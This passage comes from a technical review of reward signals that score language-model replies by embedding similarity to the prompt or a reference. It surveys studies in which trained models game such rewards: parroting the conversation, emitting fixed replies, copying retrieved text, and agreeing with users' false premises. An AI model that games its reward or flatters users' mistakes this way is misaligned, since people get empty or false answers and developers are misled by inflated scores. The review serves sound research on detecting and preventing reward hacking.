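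*Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from the monitoring-tool company Langfuse, describes and defends the same rule. A refusal doesn't address the question even when refusing is right, and counting refusals as relevant would hide the fact that a model had become more cautious. Langfuse recommends tracking refusals with a separate score.

That is sensible advice for someone watching a dashboard, but the rule could do harm in a training reward. "No, it is Canberra" commits to an answer, so a model that follows the definition shouldn't mark it as evasive. Problems arise when there is no correct answer to replace the false premise. If a user asks what a certain clinical trial found, and no such trial exists, an honest reply might be "I don't know of any trial like that", which closely resembles the examples of evasion in the instructions. An invented summary of the results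 commits to an answer, and the original question is easy to reconstruct from it.

An error here would also change the score more than an error anywhere else in the metric. In Ragas's example code, a reply that correctly dates the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. If a fabricated answer scored about the same and the honest one scored 0, the gap would be far larger than any change in cosine similarity from swapping a name. Anyone planning to train on the score should first measure how often language models make this mistake with corrections.

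### Comparisons with experts and raters

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* is an early critique from 2024, when typical systems ran on models such as Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. It used 715 questions that experts had written about technical standards. In one setup, the system found the right passage for 502 questions and the wrong one for 213. Factual correctness, a separate RAGAS score that checks an answer's statements against a reference answer, averaged 0.77 with the right passage and 0.24 with the wrong one. Average answer relevance fell only from 0.78 to 0.74.

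So answers that were mostly wrong kept nearly all of their relevance score. This fits the metric's definition, because an answer can address the question and still be false. But if a developer used the score as a reward, it would do little to discourage falsehood. The choice of encoder affected the score more than finding the right passage did. With correct passages, switching encoders raised the average from 0.78 to 0.90, which is three times the difference between right and wrong passages. In two of the seven setups tested, that difference was zero.

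The team also read the generated questions and found that some were trivial paraphrases and others were simply incorrect.

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the RAGAS metrics for the programming language R and compared its scores with two human raters' judgements. They asked 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The raters judged each answer as fully, partly or not relevant, separately from whether it was correct. The team sorted the automatic scores into the same three categories, with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75.

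The automatic score matched the raters on 90% of the anatomy answers, 80% of the policy answers and about 82% of the *Alice* answers. But the raters judged all 60 anatomy and policy answers fully relevant, so a program that always printed "fully relevant" would have matched them on every answer in those two sets.

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It was 0 for the first two texts, as it must be when the raters use only one category. For *Alice*, it was −0.066. The raters marked down a few answers there, but not the ones that received low scores from the metric.

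Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, citing a different statistic that is less affected by lopsided ratings and ranged from 0.854 to 0.946. "Strong" fairly describes how often the labels matched, but the sample had too few irrelevant answers to show whether the metric can detect one. The team also excluded questions that the source text couldn't answer, because the metric gives "I don't know" a zero and they didn't want to measure how it scores refusals. Questions with false premises would raise the same difficulty.

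### Predicting the prompt's embedding from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (April 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues propose a method called CARP. It reconstructs the question's embedding, rather than its wording as RAGAS does, and uses the result to train a reward model. They want to stop reward models from favouring replies for being long or flattering by giving more weight to whatever in a reply depends on the prompt.

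CARP starts with two vectors from LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model. The prompt's embedding *x* is the internal vector for its last token, taken from the 14th layer. For the response, a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal representation into a much longer list *u* in which only 192 entries are nonzero. Each of those entries ideally stands for one recognisable feature of the text. A linear decoder, consisting of a matrix *L* and a vector *b*, then tries to predict *x* from *u*. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) is the squared error of the prediction:

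$$\text{SAS}(u, x) = \|Lu + b - x\|^2$$

Despite the name, a *low* score means good alignment, because it means that the prompt's embedding was easy to recover.

The team trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by large language models. The four responses to a prompt share whatever the prompt called for, but each writer pads and flatters differently, so a decoder trained on all four should rely on the shared part.

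The score then enters the training of the reward model. Ordinary training reduces −log σ(*r*_c − *r*_r), where *r*_c is the reward of the response that raters chose and *r*_r that of the one they rejected. CARP adds the difference between their alignment scores, *s*_c and *s*_r:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The constant *k* sets the strength of the extra term. If the chosen response currently has a reward 1 higher than the rejected one, ordinary training gives a loss of 0.31. If the chosen response is also better aligned with the prompt, with an extra term of −0.5, the loss rises to 0.47 and the optimizer pushes the two rewards further apart. If it is worse aligned, with an extra term of +0.5, the loss falls to 0.20 and the optimizer pushes them apart less. Lu and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the result is the ordinary reward minus *k* times SAS.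 The CARP reward is therefore the reward learned from people plus a reward for how well the prompt can be recovered from the response.

### What the decoder would do with a correction

In the three-coordinate model, this decoder has one clear advantage over the cosine, which is that it doesn't penalise a correction for mentioning Canberra. The new content in a reply gives no information about the prompt, so the best decoder ignores that coordinate.

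The result is different for stance. Suppose some training prompts assert a claim and others deny it, and a share *p* of the replies take the same side as their prompt. The best linear guess at the prompt's stance is the reply's stance multiplied by 2*p* − 1, so if 90% of replies agree, the multiplier is 0.8. For a prompt with stance *s*, the decoder predicts 0.8*s* from an agreeing reply, a squared error of 0.04*s*². From a correction it predicts −0.8*s*, a squared error of 3.24*s*². The two errors would be equal only if half of all replies disagreed with their prompts, which is hardly true of ordinary training conversations.

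If real decoders behave like this, CARP removes the penalty for adding information but keeps the one for disagreeing. It would then favour agreement more specifically than the plain cosine does, but the preference might be weak, because the sparse features may capture stance only faintly.

Lu and colleagues offer a proof that the decoder's output is almost independent of artefacts such as flattery, assuming that the artefacts are independent of the prompt. Generic compliments roughly meet this assumption, because "What a great question!" can follow any prompt. The proof doesn't cover sycophancy as defined here, because what counts as agreeing with a false belief depends entirely on what the user said.

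### What the experiments measured

The main test of the decoder has the same limitation. The team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 responses that raters had preferred, 100 each from general helpfulness, mathematics and safety. Half of the rewrites were longer, and half were "more sycophantic". The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases.

The rewriting instructions required all facts, stances and conclusions to stay the same. In one example, the user asks whether tacos are a Mexican dish. The original reply explains plainly that they come from Mexico, and the rewrite opens with "Absolutely!" and calls them delightful. Both include the dubious remark that some places call tacos burritos. The error rises from 0.7713 for the original to 0.7767 for the rewrite. The 87.7% is good evidence that the decoder detects gushing and padding, but no reply in the test changes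 its position to please the user.

When the team compared preferred responses with ones that raters had rejected, the decoder picked the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. They see this as a strength because it suggests that the score adds something human preferences don't already contain. The result also means that SAS alone doesn't distinguish better replies from worse ones. When the decoder used the response's ordinary embedding instead of the sparse features, it did worse on the rewrites, at 74.7%, but picked the preferred response 60.0% of the time.

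The team then trained reward models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench. Each item in this benchmark has a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and the reward model has to score the better one higher. The overall figures are weighted averages.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary, 9B | CARP, 9B | Ordinary, 2B | CARP, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 94.69% | 97.77% | 96.93% |
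| Harder chat | 63.37% | 68.86% | 54.82% | 58.99% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 88.24% | 83.24% | 79.05% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 89.87% | 66.18% | 71.56% |
| Overall | 83.22% | 86.83% | 72.46% | 74.54% |

The overall gain comes mostly from reasoning and the harder chat items. RRM, a rival method that trains on artificially altered examples, reached 85.93% with the larger model and 75.51% with the smaller one, where it beat CARP. CARP also increased how often the larger reward model scored an on-topic reply above one that drifted, from 50.0% to 64.2% of cases. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.31% to 49.94%.

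### The threshold for refusals

Safety was one of the two categories that got worse at both sizes, and it would have got much worse without a special rule. The right reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, but SAS favours a dangerous reply that complies over a short refusal, because the dangerous reply contains much more material from which to recover the request.

Lu and colleagues noticed this and added a threshold. When the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, CARP drops the extra term and trains on the raters' preference alone. This affected about 7% of the training pairs. With the smaller model, they also tried a threshold of 1.0, so high that the extra term would almost never be dropped. Safety accuracy fell to 65.68%, compared with 83.24% for the ordinary reward model.

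This doesn't automatically bear on sycophancy, because a correction isn't a refusal. "No, it is Canberra, chosen because neither Sydney nor Melbourne would accept the other" stays on the subject and includes several details that would help recover the prompt, so SAS might give it a fairly high score.

Still, refusals and corrections both have to reject an assumption in the user's message, either that the model will help or that a claim is true. The refusals show that a score for recovering the prompt can penalise such a rejection heavily enough to override what raters wanted. The threshold wouldn't help much with corrections either, because it removes only large differences, and a correction may differ from an agreeing reply by little more than a "No" and a name. The small penalty would stay in the loss and counteract the preferences of raters who chose the correction.

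The team acknowledge a related weakness, that SAS may reward replies that are on topic but false, and they leave factual accuracy to the human preference data. That is reasonable if the raters reliably prefer corrections. If they don't, CARP has no other check on accuracy. Its claim to reduce sycophancy holds for a flattering tone but is untested for agreement with false beliefs, and the experience with refusals is a reason to expect little help there or even some harm.

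### What a direct test would need

Lu and colleagues used CARP to rank finished responses, not to train a policy, so their results don't show how a model would change under such a reward. An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same model on an ordinary reward and, for one copy, adding the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt to that reward. Both copies would then answer leading and neutral versions of the same questions. If the copy trained with the cosine term gave the suggested answer more often than the other copy on the leading versions, but not on the neutral ones, the added term would be the likely cause.

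The count would have to separate restatements, bare denials and detailed agreement. If the encoder barely registers stance, the three-coordinate model predicts more restatements and bare denials, and fewer detailed replies, whether they agree or disagree. In an experiment that recorded only whether each reply endorsed the claim, the increases in restatements and denials could cancel out. The experimenter might then conclude that the reward was harmless, even though the model had stopped telling users anything they hadn't already said.

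## Copying the prompt, and why correlation with human ratings did not reveal it

In a similar experiment published in 2022, a Swiss team trained a chatbot on automatic scores of reply quality and found that most of the scores were higher for a copy of the conversation than for a person's real reply. These scores were learned, not computed as cosines with the prompt. Developers trusted them because they agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics had.

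### The metrics that came before

In the mid-2010s, chatbot researchers usually scored a reply by comparing it with a person's reply at the same point in the conversation. BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two replies share. Other metrics used embeddings, for example by averaging each reply's word vectors and taking the cosine similarity between the two averages.

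In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared these metrics with people's judgements. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, with five possible replies to each, and asked volunteers to rate the replies from 1 to 5. On the Twitter conversations, the averaged embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the ratings, and the best version of BLEU reached 0.36. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric had a correlation clearly different from zero. Disagreement among the volunteers doesn't explain these low correlations, because when the team split them into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

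Liu and colleagues suggested that the embedding metrics measured how closely a reply kept to the topic of the human reply. In one of their examples, a Twitter user says they have never felt so sad, and the embedding metrics gave a high score to a reply that includes "i'm just so happy for you".

A year later, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on 2,460 computer-written sentences about restaurants and hotels. No metric correlated above 0.33 with people's ratings of individual sentences. Averages for whole systems looked more promising, but the team warned that they "do not identify worst-case scenarios".

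The next metrics were trained networks that read the conversation as well as the reply. ADEM (2017) still needed human ratings for training and a human reply for comparison. USR and MAUDE (both 2020) could score a reply without a human reply to compare it with.

Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* how researchers came to use metrics as training rewards. Rewards based on word overlap had led models to write disfluent text full of high-scoring words. Metrics based on meaning reduced this problem, and researchers began to routinely introduce a metric, check it against human ratings and then train on it.

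### Six scores used as rewards

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested this routine by training Blenderbot, then a leading chatbot, on six scores. Three are versions of USR. USR MLM measures how predictable the reply's words are, given the conversation. USR Ret estimates whether the reply belongs to this conversation or came from another one, and USR Full combines the two. BlenderLM is based on the probability that Blenderbot's own language model assigns to the reply. MAUDE and ATT are also trained networks, and ATT was trained to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones.

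The team paired each score with three collections of conversations: DailyDialog, which covers everyday situations; Empathetic Dialogues, where people describe emotional experiences; and PersonaChat, where strangers get to know each other. They trained a policy on each of the 18 pairs with an actor-critic method. The policy generates a reply, a second network estimates the expected reward, and replies that score above the estimate become more probable. The team did ten runs per pair, each lasting 15 epochs of 500 updates, and analysed the run with the highest reward.

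They also measured how each score rated a reply that copied the conversation so far. The table shows the results for DailyDialog, along with each score's rank correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies. The scores have different scales, so the last two columns are comparable only within a row.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Human replies | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
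| USR Full | 0.559 | 7.904 | 9.429 |
| USR Ret | 0.561 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| USR MLM | 0.138 | 0.409 | 0.811 |
| MAUDE | 0.211 | 0.898 | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| ATT | 0.154 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Copying scored higher than the human replies in 12 of the 18 pairs. Only ATT scored the human replies higher in all three collections. MAUDE scored them higher on PersonaChat, by 0.951 to 0.898, and slightly higher on Empathetic Dialogues. USR Ret gave the two almost equal scores on PersonaChat.

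The human figures need some care because, on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, they match one comparison chatbot's figures to the last digit on five of the six scores. Either the table contains an error or that chatbot chose from a list that included the human replies. PersonaChat has no such match, and copying still wins clearly there under USR Full, by 8.933 to 7.512.

The design of the scores probably explains much of this. A word is easier to predict if it has already appeared in the conversation, which would raise a copy's score under USR MLM and BlenderLM. USR Ret was trained to separate real replies from random ones, and a copy does not look like a random reply. Encoders trained only on random negatives have a similar weakness.

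### What the trained chatbots said

In 13 of the 18 pairs, the policy ended up giving one fixed reply to every conversation. In 3 it repeated the conversation back, sometimes changing "you" to "I", and in 2 it filled a template with words from the conversation. When the team scored these strategies, 15 of the 18 scored higher than the human replies.

Many of the fixed replies were bland and grammatical. For example, after training on BlenderLM with PersonaChat, the chatbot told everyone that something sounded like a lot of fun and asked about their spare time. Training on ATT produced strings of exclamation marks and swear words, which scored an average of 0.813 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.0024 for human replies. So ATT was not a safe reward, even though it resisted copying.

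The parroting could be literal. In one DailyDialog conversation, a patient says they felt fine until an hour ago and then doubled over, and the doctor asks about recent exercise. Replying as the patient, the policy trained on USR Ret repeated the complaint and then the doctor's question. The reply scored 0.9986 out of 1.

An example of one of the two templates shows that USR Full can give a high score to a reply that repeats the prompt without agreeing with it. Someone in Empathetic Dialogues says that a presentation went well and that being prepared gave them confidence. The policy trained on USR Full responds, "i don't think i gained confidence by being so prepared", then says it is sorry to hear that and asks what they mean. Like the bare denial about Sydney, this reuses the other person's words to reject what they said. The reply scored 9.068, while human replies averaged 7.611.

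Training on a score that overrates copying didn't always produce a model that copies, because training often missed the highest-scoring trick. Under USR MLM on DailyDialog, copying would have scored 0.811, but the policy learned a fixed reply that scored 0.505. A fixed reply may be easier to find because the policy can learn it without using the conversation.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about similarity rewards. The team selected the best of ten runs, so the result shows what a policy can learn to exploit, not what it typically learns. Their update rule also lacks the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most importantly, the conversations were ordinary chat, and the team didn't test whether the policy endorsed false claims. The results support the prediction that some automatic scores reward restatement, but they don't establish that those scores favour agreement.

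### Why a good correlation gave no warning

USR Full and USR Ret had the highest correlations with human ratings in all three collections, between 0.52 and 0.61. ATT's correlations were 0.15, 0.39 and −0.10. A developer choosing a reward by this measure would have picked USR Full or USR Ret, which both overrated copying, and rejected ATT, the only score that never overrated it.

The correlations came from 600 to 800 replies per collection, written by people and ordinary chatbots. Few such replies are likely to repeat the conversation word for word, so the ratings could reveal little about the scores that copies receive.

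Including a few copies might not have helped much. Suppose people rank 20 replies from worst to best, and the worst is a copy of the user's message. A scorer puts the other 19 in exactly the order people chose, but places the copy at the top. The copy is then 19 places out and each of the others is one place out, so the squared differences add up to 361 + 19 = 380. The rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 380}{20 \times (20^2 - 1)} \approx 0.71$$

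This correlation is higher than any that Deriu and colleagues measured, but a developer who used the scorer to pick the best of these 20 replies would get the worst one.

Training also searches for whatever scores highest. Wang and colleagues describe how a higher reward goes with better quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial features can dominate the scores of these outputs, so a correlation measured on ordinary replies may not hold later in training.

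An average can also hide poor performance on a rare kind of prompt. For example, a scorer might pick the better of two replies 80% of the time on ordinary prompts, which make up 95% of a test, but only 30% of the time on the 5% with false premises. Its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%. That is only 2.5 points lower than if it did equally well on both kinds, and chance alone could easily produce such a difference in a test with 200 pairs. But the scorer picks the worse reply on 70% of false-premise prompts, so training on it would tend to make the model worse at those prompts.

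The overall correlation can also understate how well a metric spots bad sentences. In Novikova and colleagues' data, fewer than 7% of sentences had low ratings. The word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human ratings for sentences that people had rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 for the rest. You have to test a rare class separately to know how a scorer handles it.

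Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this with a recent reward model that checks answers to questions about images against a list of criteria. The model was 95.0% accurate on ordinary responses. The team then constructed 1,000 abnormal responses and counted how often the model gave them undeserved credit. The rate was 1.5% for irrelevant responses, 11.5% for responses that never stated a final answer, and 18.0% for responses designed to fool the model.

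They also tried leaving out the step in which a fixed program, instead of a language model, checks the extracted answer. Accuracy on ordinary responses rose slightly, to 95.3%, but the two higher error rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%. A comparison based only on ordinary accuracy would slightly favour the less robust version.

Gehrmann cites related work on reward-model benchmarks by Frick and colleagues, who found that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's performance predicted the quality of the resulting policy better than averages did. For sycophancy, a pessimistic summary would have to include false-premise prompts as a separate category.

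### Does the weakness persist?

Dialogue researchers now use test replies that borrow words from the conversation but don't fit it. *DRE* (2025) reproduces instructions for writing them with words from the conversation or related words, such as synonyms and antonyms. On such replies, *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between USR and human judgements. Evaluators based on large language models did best among the existing methods it compared.

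Search engines are a closer parallel to prompt similarity, because they score a passage against a user's query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to judge about 4,200 passages that people had already rated. Several of the larger models agreed with people about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. But the passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. When the team added query words to random or irrelevant passages, many of the models became more likely to call them relevant. Like Deriu and colleagues, they concluded that good overall agreement had hidden the problem. The tested models, which include Claude 3 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

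Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found that encoders from the BGE, E5 and Arctic families often ranked meaningless text first if it repeated the query, ahead of passages that answered it. By contrast, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, almost never called such text relevant, though it was much easier to mislead with a good passage that had an unrelated sentence added. Larger encoders were generally no more robust than smaller ones. The two studies disagree about how easily query words fool a judge, perhaps because they used different models, but embeddings are clearly vulnerable to repetition, as one would expect from cosine similarity.

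Training on a reward model can also produce replies that stay on topic without being useful. In an example from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the 2025 study's trained model was asked to compare prices in the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It wrote at length about Caribbean travel and never made the comparison. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

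The most recent evidence is stronger. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions using retrieved passages, which are part of the prompt. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that the passages support, according to an automatic checker. If the checker accepts a share *s*_c of copied sentences and *s*_a of the model's own, and a share ρ of sentences are copied, then

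$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the model's own sentences score 0.80 (*s*_a) and copied sentences score 0.95 (*s*_c), raising the copied share from 40% to 70% lifts the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. Real checkers do favour copied sentences. On one set of questions, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself failed the check 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied.

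When Pham and colleagues trained this model with GRPO, it learned to copy, unlike Blenderbot in most of the 2022 runs. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, and the copied share of the model's text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and a measure of whether the answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

A penalty on copying reduced the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. The share of "vacuous" sentences, which the checker accepts based on the question alone, rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. One example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Some of these sentences may come from the refusals, but the definition also covers restatements of the question, so the penalty may have led the model to repeat the question instead of copying another part of the prompt.

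Two current language models compared whole answers from the original model with those from four models trained on the support reward with a penalty for drift. Their instructions were designed to favour neither copying nor padding. Across five sets of questions, they preferred the trained models' answers in only about 43% to 44% of comparisons. A judge that sees the whole answer can evidently detect a loss of quality that a sentence-by-sentence reward misses.

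Copying a retrieved passage is still different from endorsing a user's mistake, because the passage is usually there as evidence. The same reward would become dangerous if the checker also treated the user's message as evidence, since "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would then count as fully supported. Pham and colleagues' method avoids this particular problem by giving no credit to copied or vacuous sentences, so a restatement of the user's claim should earn nothing. But an agreeing reply that adds true details about Sydney's harbour could still earn credit for them, because the rule tests whether each sentence adds something supported, not whether the whole answer corrects the user.

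## Rewards that compare the response with a reference answer

Repeating the prompt raises the reward less when the reward compares the response with a reference answer, which the model doesn't see during training. Such a reward can favour the user's view only through the reference, but even when the reference is correct, the reward may only weakly favour responses that correct the user.

### The training loop

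This is standard reinforcement learning on prompts that already have good answers. A frozen encoder embeds each sampled response and the reference answer, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses the simplest form of this loop. The policy wrote eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts, which came with answers that people had labelled as good. The reward used an encoder with 33 million parameters in one version and 8 billion in another. The paper's formula compares only the response and the reference answer, but its introduction describes embedding each of them together with the prompt. That would probably raise every cosine and shrink the differences between responses, because both texts would contain the prompt.

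Some developers reshape the cosine before training on it. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, in which a stronger model writes the references, replaces negative cosines with 0 and raises the rest to a power α of at least 1:

$$R = \big(\max(0, \cos(f(y), f(y^*)))\big)^{\alpha}$$

A larger α widens the gap in reward between a very close match and a fairly close one, but it can't change their order. A wrong reply that is closer to the reference than a right one still gets the higher reward.

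Not every method that uses a reference embeds it. For example, *RLPR* (2025) rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable.

### How the reference sets the direction

Suppose the reference for the prompt about Sydney is the full correction, which names Canberra and explains the choice. In the three-coordinate model, the reference's embedding is (3, −*s*, 2). The table shows the cosine between each reply's embedding and the reference's. It also includes the short correction "No, it's Canberra", which has a new-content value of 1.

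| Reply | Embedding | Cosine when *s* = 1 | Cosine when *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | (3, −*s*, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short correction | (3, −*s*, 1) | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| Agreement with detail | (3, *s*, 2) | 0.857 | 0.986 |
| Bare denial | (3, −*s*, 0) | 0.845 | 0.833 |
| Restatement | (3, *s*, 0) | 0.676 | 0.817 |

The full correction scores highest and the restatement lowest, the reverse of their order under similarity to the prompt. A correct reference does favour the right side. But the detailed agreement, which endorses the user's mistake, loses by very little. Its cosine with the reference is

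$$\frac{13 - s^2}{13 + s^2}$$

This is 0.857 when *s* is 1 and 0.986 when *s* is 0.3. The second value is also higher than the score of the short correction, which is right but less detailed than the reference. The short correction scores higher only when *s* is above about 0.48, and the negated sentences discussed earlier corresponded to values between 0.3 and 0.42.

In GRPO training, if a group consists of the full correction, the detailed agreement, the bare denial and the restatement, and *s* is 0.3, their advantages are about 1.08, 0.91, −0.90 and −1.09. The update reinforces the detailed agreement almost as strongly as the correction and makes the truthful bare denial less probable, even though the reference is right.

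The model exaggerates the problem by treating a harbour and an opera house as the same new content as Canberra, which a real encoder would distinguish. The harder case is a wrong reply worded like the reference, such as "Yes, it is Sydney, chosen because neither Canberra nor Melbourne would accept the other as capital." This reply differs from the reference only in its first word and the order of the names.

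If the reference is the detailed agreement instead, the same arithmetic works against the truth. Cosine is symmetric, so the full correction now scores 0.857 or 0.986 and the agreement scores 1. Suppose a share *q* of the references for false-premise prompts agree with the user, and the rest are corrections. Averaged over many such prompts, the score of the detailed agreement minus that of the correction is

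$$(2q - 1)(1 - c)$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two replies. When *q* is 10%, agreement loses by 0.11 if *s* is 1 and by only 0.011 if *s* is 0.3. When *q* is above 50%, agreement wins.

The main risk comes from references written by a model. If the parent model defers to the user when it answers a leading question, the reference will contain the user's belief, and the reward will favour responses that agree with it. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the parent a neutral version of each question and giving the child the leading version.

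### Reasons to use these rewards

Similarity to a reference gives graded feedback where an exact check gives almost none. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* compares the two kinds of reward, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the child and GPT-4o-mini as the parent. The exact check gave 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. The five tasks were mixing colours, naming antonyms, sorting words into categories, copying text, and rewriting positive sentences as negative ones.

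GPT-2 so rarely produced a correct output that the exact reward stayed near zero in all five tasks, even after 100,000 training episodes. When every response gets 0, the reward provides no signal for improving the model. The similarity reward gave partial credit and rose to 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.6–0.8 for copying and 0.35–0.5 for categories.

These figures are average rewards, though, not the share of correct outputs. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, so in the antonym task a child that repeated the original adjective might also have scored well.

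The sentiment task is the closest of the five to disagreeing with a user, because the reference reverses what the prompt says. The reward quickly jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the child's outputs became almost deterministic. The paper's interpretation is that the child had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well, but repeating a single stock sentence could produce the same curves. Counting how many outputs were negative would have settled the question.

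The other studies give better evidence of real gains. Wang, Wong and Belkin compared their reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the exact words of the same human-labelled answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to open-ended instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.34% of comparisons after training on similarity and 21.01% after supervised fine-tuning. It won 30.73% after supervised fine-tuning followed by training on similarity.

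One likely reason is that a similarity reward lets the model word its answer differently from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* argues this for languages with little available text, where learning the exact wording of a few references could do more harm than good.

Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, use cosine similarity less directly. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write three answers to each question in a dataset of search queries, then ranked the answers by their cosine similarity to the dataset's own answer. They trained a reward model on the resulting pairs and used it to train the Llama model.

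They tested the trained model on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset not used in training. With search results in the prompt, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 66.90% to 77.36%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 53.31%. Without search results, the share rose only from 57.14% to 59.63%. They report the best of five trials for each generation task, so a typical run may have done somewhat worse.

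Exact matching is a useful test here because it doesn't depend on the similarity measure used in training. But unlike a fixed cosine with the reference, the extra reward model could learn to favour answers that fit the user's assumptions, because it takes the question as input as well as the answer. This could happen if such answers often ranked higher in the training pairs.

*Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, 2026) learns a weighted distance between the embeddings of the generated answer and the reference. On a reasoning task, training on this distance worked as well as training on rewards that used the true answers directly. This is encouraging for subjects without an automatic checker, although one task isn't enough to show how widely the result holds.

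Giving stance more weight could also help corrections. Suppose the stance term of the squared distance in the three-coordinate model is multiplied by a weight *w*. When *s* is 0.3, the squared distance from the full correction is 0.36*w* for the detailed agreement and 1 for the short correction. The agreement is closer with no extra weight (*w* = 1), but the short correction is closer once *w* exceeds about 2.8. A developer would still need training examples in which stance decides whether an answer is right, because without them training would not raise *w*.

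Another advantage is that comparing a response with a reference can take less computation than running a reward model. *BLEUBERI* (2025) rewards overlap with the reference using BLEU, which needs no neural network. Models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on a reward model across four benchmarks, and scoring was up to 48 times faster than with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where two correct answers may share few words.

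### Plausible errors and *The Semantic Illusion*

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether embeddings can separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which gains on ordinary questions don't show. The test used systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Detectors had to find hallucinations, meaning answers that the documents don't support. The documents take the place of the reference answer, and the detectors treat an answer far from all of them as suspicious.

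Sinha used about 600 known hallucinations to choose a cut-off that would flag 95% of them. A detector's coverage is the share of hallucinations it actually flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of faithful answers it flags.

The detector had no false positives when the wrong answers came from other questions, which is an easy test because such answers are usually about something else. HaluEval instead pairs correct answers with plausible errors written by ChatGPT. On this collection, text-embedding-3-large, the strongest OpenAI embedding tested, had a coverage of 94.9% but flagged every faithful answer, a false-positive rate of 100%. An LLM judge had a false-positive rate of only 7%. Sinha's abstract calls this judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

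The embedding's 100% false-positive rate means it did about as well as guessing, not that it got everything backwards, since flagging 95% of the answers at random would give a rate of 95%. The judge also had an easier task, because it caught only 67% of the hallucinations, and a low false-positive rate is easier to achieve when fewer hallucinations have to be caught.

Sinha checked whether the difference in coverage explained the gap in false-positive rates, using an ensemble that combined embedding similarity with an entailment model and token-level matching. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 90.2% at 80.6% coverage. Sinha estimates that it would be about 78% at 67% coverage, the judge's level, compared with 7% for the judge. The difference in coverage therefore explains only part of the gap, and the ensemble is still no better than random flagging at the lower coverage.

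A more important limit for training is that Sinha's detector applies one cut-off to every question, while GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the right and wrong answers have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 for one question, and 0.60 and 0.55 for another. A similarity reward would rank both pairs correctly, but a detector would need a cut-off above 0.75 to flag both wrong answers, and it would then also flag the right answer to the second question. Sinha's results therefore don't show how often a similarity reward would score a wrong answer above a right one for the same question, and the reward could well do better than the detector.

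### Longer answers and PrefBERT

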